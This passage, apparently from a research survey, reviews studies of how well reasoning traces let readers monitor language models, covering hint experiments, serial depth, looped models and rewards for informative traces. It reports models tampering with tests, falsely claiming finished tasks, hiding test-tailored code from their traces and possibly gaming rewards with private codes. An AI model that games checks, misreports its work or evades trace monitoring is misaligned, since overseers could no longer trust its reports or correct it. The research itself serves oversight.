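Guan and colleagues tested readers on more than hints. In some tasks, the model's actions reveal the property. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have tampered with something. In others, any correct solution must use one of a few known methods. One physics problem is to find the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in its lifetime. Experts identified three valid routes to the answer, and the reader had to find one of them in the trace. These questions have no clear negative cases, so the score is the true positive rate.

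The main reader, GPT-5 Thinking, did much better when given only the trace than when given only the actions and final answers, at every level of reasoning effort. It generally did best when given everything. A trace can therefore be a better guide than the actions to properties such as why a model gave an answer, even if the trace omits part of the computation.

Predictions also tended to improve when the model wrote longer traces. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to read, though it used more computation in total. During reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the average score rose at first and then mostly held steady, though Codex Max's score dropped considerably midway through. The average score largely followed the length of the traces.

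The hint experiments seem to conflict with this, but they don't isolate the effect of length. Anthropic found that traces were shorter when the model disclosed the hint than when it didn't, and Young found no consistent relationship between length and disclosure across models. Guan and colleagues instead made the same models reason for longer. In the hint experiments, a hard question might have produced a long trace and also made the model more likely to rely on the hint.

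Even with the traces, the reader still missed many cases in which a model claimed to have completed a task when the tools for it didn't work. Guan and colleagues suggest that a model needs no reasoning to make such a false claim, which fits METR's account of easy hints. They also report, as a preliminary result, that asking the model follow-up questions and showing the reader its new reasoning substantially improved many of the predictions. They used only OpenAI models as readers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in the comparison.

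### Does the trace list every factor?

A trace might disclose a hint but leave out most of the reasoning about the question itself. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures verbosity, defined as whether the trace lists every factor needed to solve the task. Several strong models each list the factors, and Claude 4 Sonnet merges their lists. A smaller model then checks which of these factors appear in the trace written without a hint. The researchers combine this result with a test of whether the trace written with a hint mentions the hint.

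For the question about Friday's flight, the list might include which flight the user means, where the current departure time is recorded and whether the airline has changed it. A trace that mentions only the first two would score lower, even if it contained nothing false and led to the right time.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest combined score, at 78.3 per cent, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 68.8 per cent. Reasoning models scored higher than ordinary ones. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 67.3 per cent, compared with 42.2 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B.

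The factors come from other models, so verbosity measures whether a trace covers what a solution is thought to need, not what this model used. A model could list every factor and then answer from memory. It could also find a valid solution that the list doesn't cover.

Meek and colleagues also score traces where the model kept its answer despite the hint, which made up 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Earlier studies left these traces out, and including them shows how a model treats information it doesn't follow. Many of them didn't mention the hint. But if the hint had no influence, omitting it didn't hide anything that affected the answer.

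The hardest of the three question sets, GPQA-Diamond, had the lowest combined scores. This partly conflicts with the idea that difficult tasks make models write out more of their reasoning. But a model may write down the steps it needs most and still omit many of the factors that affect its answer, especially if a hard question involves more of them.

### Problems with the evaluations

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) identifies a limit of the score for hints. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done in the same run without the hint, which nobody can observe. A reader can tell from the 71 per cent in the earlier example how many answers the hint must have caused, but not which ones. The reader could therefore flag enough answers to get a full score and still include some that the hint did not cause.

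Researchers also have to discard questions where the hint has little effect. Choosing questions and scoring the reader on the same samples would favour questions where the effect looked large by chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results on the released tests, therefore uses separate samples for the two steps.

Critics pointed out in 2026 that the filter can leave different questions for different models, which makes their scores hard to compare. When they tried one set of 500 maths questions on three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, only 3 to 5 per cent of the questions passed the filter on average.

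The tests based on impossible coding tasks have a different problem, because some of the tasks are possible. One required a program of at most 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one with 93. The evaluation would count this as cheating and mark down a reader that correctly found nothing wrong. Other requirements were so extreme that the model took them for typos. It changed the tests and explained why, which is less clearly cheating.

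Adding a hint can also change how much the trace affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 examples with and without a hint. In 58 the model switched to the hinted answer, in 37 it already gave that answer, and in 5 it did not give the hinted answer. The hint sharply reduced the number of steps in the trace that affected the answer, even in the 37 examples where the answer stayed the same. The number hardly changed in the 5 examples where the model did not follow the hint, but 5 are too few for a firm conclusion. A model may therefore rely less on its written reasoning in a hint experiment than when it answers the same question without a hint.

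## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

An ordinary transformer has to carry out a long enough chain of serial steps partly in text, but it needs to write down only the steps it can't do in its activations before the next token. A model that can do more in one forward pass can therefore leave more out of its written reasoning.

### Following a ball under three cups

Suppose a ball is under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right, then the left and middle again. A model that writes its reasoning can record the ball's position after each swap: middle, right, left, middle. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current swap, so the model can handle a longer list of swaps by writing a longer trace, without needing a deeper network. The locks in the file-system experiment were a simpler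 case of the same problem.

Without writing a trace, the model has to get from the whole list to the final position in one pass. It can combine the swaps in pairs instead of taking them one at a time. The first two swaps together move a ball from left to right, from middle to left and from right to middle. The last two happen to have the same combined effect. Applying that effect twice takes a ball from left to right, then to the middle. The model would then reach the right answer in two rounds of work instead of four.

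Combining n swaps in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, so 16 swaps need 4 rounds and 1,000 need 10. A network with a fixed number of layers must eventually fail as the list gets longer, but if each layer did one round, 30 layers could in principle handle about a billion swaps. A real network would first have to learn the pairing method, and some tasks probably have no such shortcut.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, connect this limit with the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another. Merrill, Sabharwal and others have shown that circuits of limited depth can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal also analysed transformers that write intermediate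 tokens. They showed that, under some assumptions about the architecture, a transformer can track any system with finitely many states, such as the cups, by writing a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input.

Most theorists believe that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, such as planning when actions have uncertain results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. But the theory only describes what happens as inputs grow, so we can't use it to determine which problems of ordinary size a particular model can solve.

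### The longest unwritten chain

To compare real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of basic operations between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding n numbers counts as a chain of log₂ n operations.

By this method, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, at most 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. These are upper limits on the number of elementary arithmetic operations done one after another, and thousands of such operations may amount to only a few steps that a person would recognise as reasoning.

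More parameters don't necessarily mean more depth. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. The same program calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

Changing how information passes between tokens can make a much larger difference. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations at each position, and K the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The formulas omit constant factors.

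| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token | (L + T) · log D |
| Model that feeds its final activations back in K times | K · L · (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of activations | No fixed limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more exact estimate for a standard transformer:

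depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17).

For a network with 60 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, the figure is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If the same network fed its activations back 1,000 times without writing anything readable, the figure would be about 4.9 million.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models has grown slowly, and that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have made longer chains of computation possible mainly by having models write more. The measure has flaws, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long chains of arithmetic that takes very little compute, and Sheffield and colleagues don't consider this a real increase in its capacity to reason.

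The result also depends on what counts as readable. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens in parallel and revises the draft over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of one such model at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the information passed between steps, and at 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human material and developers haven't since given it a different kind of content. They include text that has become garbled during reinforcement learning so that anyone can calculate the depth before training begins. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a person may not be able to follow them.

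### When does the trace have to do the work?

Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished reasoning traces that a model needs to reach its answer from those it doesn't. According to the summary in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), an unnecessary trace may rationalise an answer the model has already computed, while a necessary trace has to do part of the computation, so a reader should be able to learn from it.

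By this argument, traces are most trustworthy when the model can't do the task in one pass. If the mail agent had to work out a journey time across several stops and time zones, the intermediate results in its trace would probably be the ones it used. It is less certain that the reasons it writes for an easy choice between two tools are the ones it used. In METR's experiments with difficult hints, the traces nearly always contained the necessary calculations, which supports this argument.

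Bürger and colleagues object that a task can require a trace without requiring one for the factor a reader wants to know about. In a medical diagnosis, the model may need to write out a conversion of laboratory values, after which the patient's age can affect the answer within one pass. They distinguish four levels:

- **Level 0.** The model may be able to reach the answer without a trace.
- **Level 1.** The model needs a trace to reach the answer, but the factor can enter separately.
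- **Level 2.** The factor can't act separately from the trace. It might, for example, slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
- **Level 3.** The model must devote several consecutive passes mainly to the factor.

To study level 1, the researchers chose cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly without a trace. They then compared answers with and without one piece of information, and kept only cases where it raised the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. Suppose a model that writes a trace is right 50 per cent of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it isn't. Using the previous section's calculation for hints, sex influenced at least 0.10/0.50, or 20 per cent, of the right answers. If fewer than 20 per cent of the traces for right answers mention this influence, some traces omit it.

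On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the right answers for which the model needed a trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. A diagnosis fixed before the trace can't explain the omission, because the model couldn't have reached the diagnosis by then. The test shows that the model needed further passes, but not that it needed the meaning of the words it wrote during them.

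Bürger and colleagues expect traces to reveal a factor at level 3 if the model has to spend enough consecutive passes on it. They haven't tested this, and they note that a model could in principle write unrelated tokens during those passes.

A result from information theory also separates the trace's usefulness to the model from its usefulness to a reader. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt x, trace z, output o and a property y of that output, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive

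I(o; z | x) = I(y; z | x) + I(o; z | y, x).

The left side is the information the trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The right side splits that information into two terms, the first about the property and the second about the rest of the output.

Suppose the mail agent chooses one of two tools and one of two date ranges, with all four combinations equally likely. A trace that settles the date range but leaves the tool open provides one bit of information about the call and none about the tool. The trace matters to the output, but someone who read it could predict the tool no better than by guessing.

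### How the limit is moving

A network's depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and training affects how close the model gets to that limit. For example, developers can train a model to carry out several formerly written steps in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the network's depth. Measuring what models can do without written reasoning is therefore a useful addition to calculating depth. Researchers sometimes express this ability as a time horizon, based on how long people need for the tasks a model can do this way.

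OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how much a model can work out without writing it down, as well as controllability, or how well the model can shape the contents of its trace. If a model can freely choose what to write and still reach the same answer, the trace is weaker evidence of how it computed that answer.

The study found that models reasoned better without a written trace when their base models, the versions before further training, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning could increase controllability, as could training on text written by models.

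OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also presents evidence linking lower perplexity to a greater ability to work without written reasoning. The link is plausible because human texts often state a result without the working, so a model must do some unwritten computation to predict the result. But a correlation between models doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, because models that predict text better usually differ in size and training too.

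The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. AISI had predicted such a decline in May 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties have weakened faster than AISI anticipated.

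A model may write informative reasoning even when it could reach the answer without writing any. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, models often wrote out how they decoded a hint that they could have decoded silently. But as models get better at reasoning without text, readers have to rely more on models' habit of writing out their reasoning and less on the limits of what a model can compute in a forward pass.

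### Feeding activations back in

Sampling discards information about the alternatives. Suppose the mail agent gives search_mail a probability of 0.90 and read_calendar 0.08, and the program draws search_mail. The token itself doesn't show how likely read_calendar was. In latent reasoning, the model passes activations to its next step instead of a word. These activations are a long list of numbers that can represent several options at once, with more weight on some than on others, so the model can delay choosing between them.

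Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this, Coconut, in 2024. Coconut uses the model's final activations as the next input instead of sampling a token, and returns to words to answer. Each unwritten step adds to the operations the model performs between one piece of readable text and the next.

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Two runs through 60 layers are about as deep as one run through 120, so looping isn't necessarily a radical change. But developers can increase the number of loops without adding layers, and some designs let that number vary from one input to the next.

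Some proposed designs write ordinary tokens while also passing activations from step to step. The readable text doesn't restore the old limit on unwritten computation. Sheffield and colleagues count the whole chain of activations in such a model as unwritten computation, because a computation can run along it from beginning to end without depending on the text.

These designs may already be affecting leading systems. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They think greater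 depth might explain why the traces are less informative, but they don't consider this established.

### Changing an answer without writing

A looped model can be easier to study than one might expect, given that it doesn't write out its reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) examined Huginn-0125, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It processes a question in two initial layers, runs a block of four layers repeatedly, and produces its answer through two final layers. With 30 repetitions, the question passes through the equivalent of 124 layers.

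Because the model's training used varying numbers of repetitions, its final layers can produce an answer after any of them. Cui and Ye could therefore read off the probability of each option at every step:

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁), pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ)).

Here R is the repeated block, hᵢ its activations after i repetitions, C the final layers, and softmax the function that turns their output into probabilities. The result, pᵢ, is what the model would answer if it stopped after i repetitions. This requires no added text that might affect the answer, unlike forcing an answer partway through a trace.

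The experiment used 260 questions with four options each and presented the options in 25 different orders. One question explains that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are. The model's probabilities were fairly even at first, then highest for "fish", and finally highest for the right answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three consecutive steps, but a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, such as "fish" for a question about starfish. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 per cent for four options. Their table of abandoned answers includes only the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer comparison, but 72 per cent is still far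 above it.

The figure therefore describes which mistake the model tended to abandon, not how often it ended up right. Only 52 per cent of reversals led to the correct answer. The model was more accurate when it backtracked than when it did not, and the paper concludes that revising helps. But nobody tested whether the model would do worse if it were prevented from revising. Questions with a tempting wrong option may have produced both the early mistake and the later recovery.

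The model's probabilities kept changing for 54 per cent more steps when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. Obviously unrelated options therefore shortened the process by about 35 per cent, not the 54 per cent given in the abstract. When none of the options was correct, the model remained uncertain through all 30 steps.

The model clearly shifts between answers without writing anything, but it is less certain whether this amounts to search. Early uncertainty followed by a preference could also come from gradually refining one estimate. The questions also gave the model four options, so it didn't have to generate moves or work out consequences, and the study covers only one small model.

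### When ordinary training improves traces

A model can have a low depth and still write uninformative traces, so training matters as well as architecture. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer sometimes makes traces more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that whether this happens depends on the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on different kinds of task and tracked the monitorability score from the previous section. The table shows changes in this score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the two models.

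| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, although using the best score from the first 300 steps somewhat exaggerates the early gains. Varied data and tasks that reward following instructions helped most. Qwen3-4B's best score rose from 0.542 to 0.639 when it was trained further on instruction-following tasks after the other kinds of task. It then had 1,200 training steps instead of 800, so the instruction-following tasks may not account for the whole difference.

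Better task performance didn't reliably come with more informative traces. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in informativeness mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to a stronger influence of the trace on the answer. A model that pays more attention to the prompt could mention hints more often without relying more on its written reasoning.

Harder test questions had lower scores, which seems to contradict the view that difficulty makes traces trustworthy. But most of these tests involve hints, and a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard. As in the medical diagnoses, the model may need the trace to work through the question but not to use the factor the reader is looking for.

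### Rewarding traces for being informative

Developers can also train for informative traces directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. For each prompt, the model writes n traces with outputs. The reward for trace zᵢ and output oᵢ is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

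The first term in the brackets is high if the output is likely after its own trace. The second term subtracts how likely the same output is, on average, after all the traces for that prompt.

Suppose the mail agent writes two traces, one about the airline's confirmation and one about the calendar. The probability of calling search_mail is 0.9 after the first and 0.2 after the second, so the average is 0.55. If the agent calls search_mail after the first trace, and the call counts as one token, the reward is log(0.9/0.55), or about 0.49. If the probability were 0.9 after both traces, the reward would be zero, because the trace would make no difference to the call.

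A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting its trace with one word before every mail search and another before every calendar lookup. The training therefore penalises the model for changing which output it produces after a given trace. It also gives the same reward to all traces above a certain level of informativeness, so that training concentrates on improving the less informative ones. The reward uses the model's own probabilities rather than an outside reader's judgement, so a high reward doesn't guarantee that a person could extract the information from the trace.

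In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. Another language model rated how completely and legibly the traces presented the reasoning. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

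In another experiment, a model often wrote programs tailored to the visible tests and had learned to leave this out of its trace. The table shows how the training changed the programs and how well a reader could identify the tailored programs from the traces. For comparison, another version of the model received a reward for length alone and wrote traces of about the same length.

| Model | Tailored programs (%) | Of these, identified from the trace (%) | Other programs wrongly flagged (%) |
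|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| After the new training | 26.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Reward for length alone | 64.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The model therefore changed what it did as well as what it wrote. To separate the two changes, Anwar and colleagues had one version of the model write programs from the other version's traces. Most of the improvement in the programs came from the new traces, which the old version could already turn into correct code, so the written plan evidently influenced the action here.

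Copying the answer into the trace would be another easy way to earn the reward. Removing detected copies hardly affected the results, so copying doesn't explain them.

The evidence is weaker for models whose traces had not been degraded. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. On ethical judgements, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's traces with at least one such passage rose from 15 to 18 per cent, or from 24 to 32 per cent when the prompt favoured one answer. Both increases are within statistical uncertainty. The traces also became about twice as long, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

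On tests with harmful requests, readers became better at predicting from partial traces whether the model's response would be safe. With one reader and one set of requests, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) rose from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent, although the traces were shorter. The partial traces had become less misleading, because they less often contained a plan that the model then didn't carry out. The measured influence of the traces on the responses did not increase.

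These experiments all involve a single response to a prompt. For an agent that acts over many turns, the program would have to generate and score many alternative continuations. That would take more computation, and Anwar and colleagues leave it to future work.
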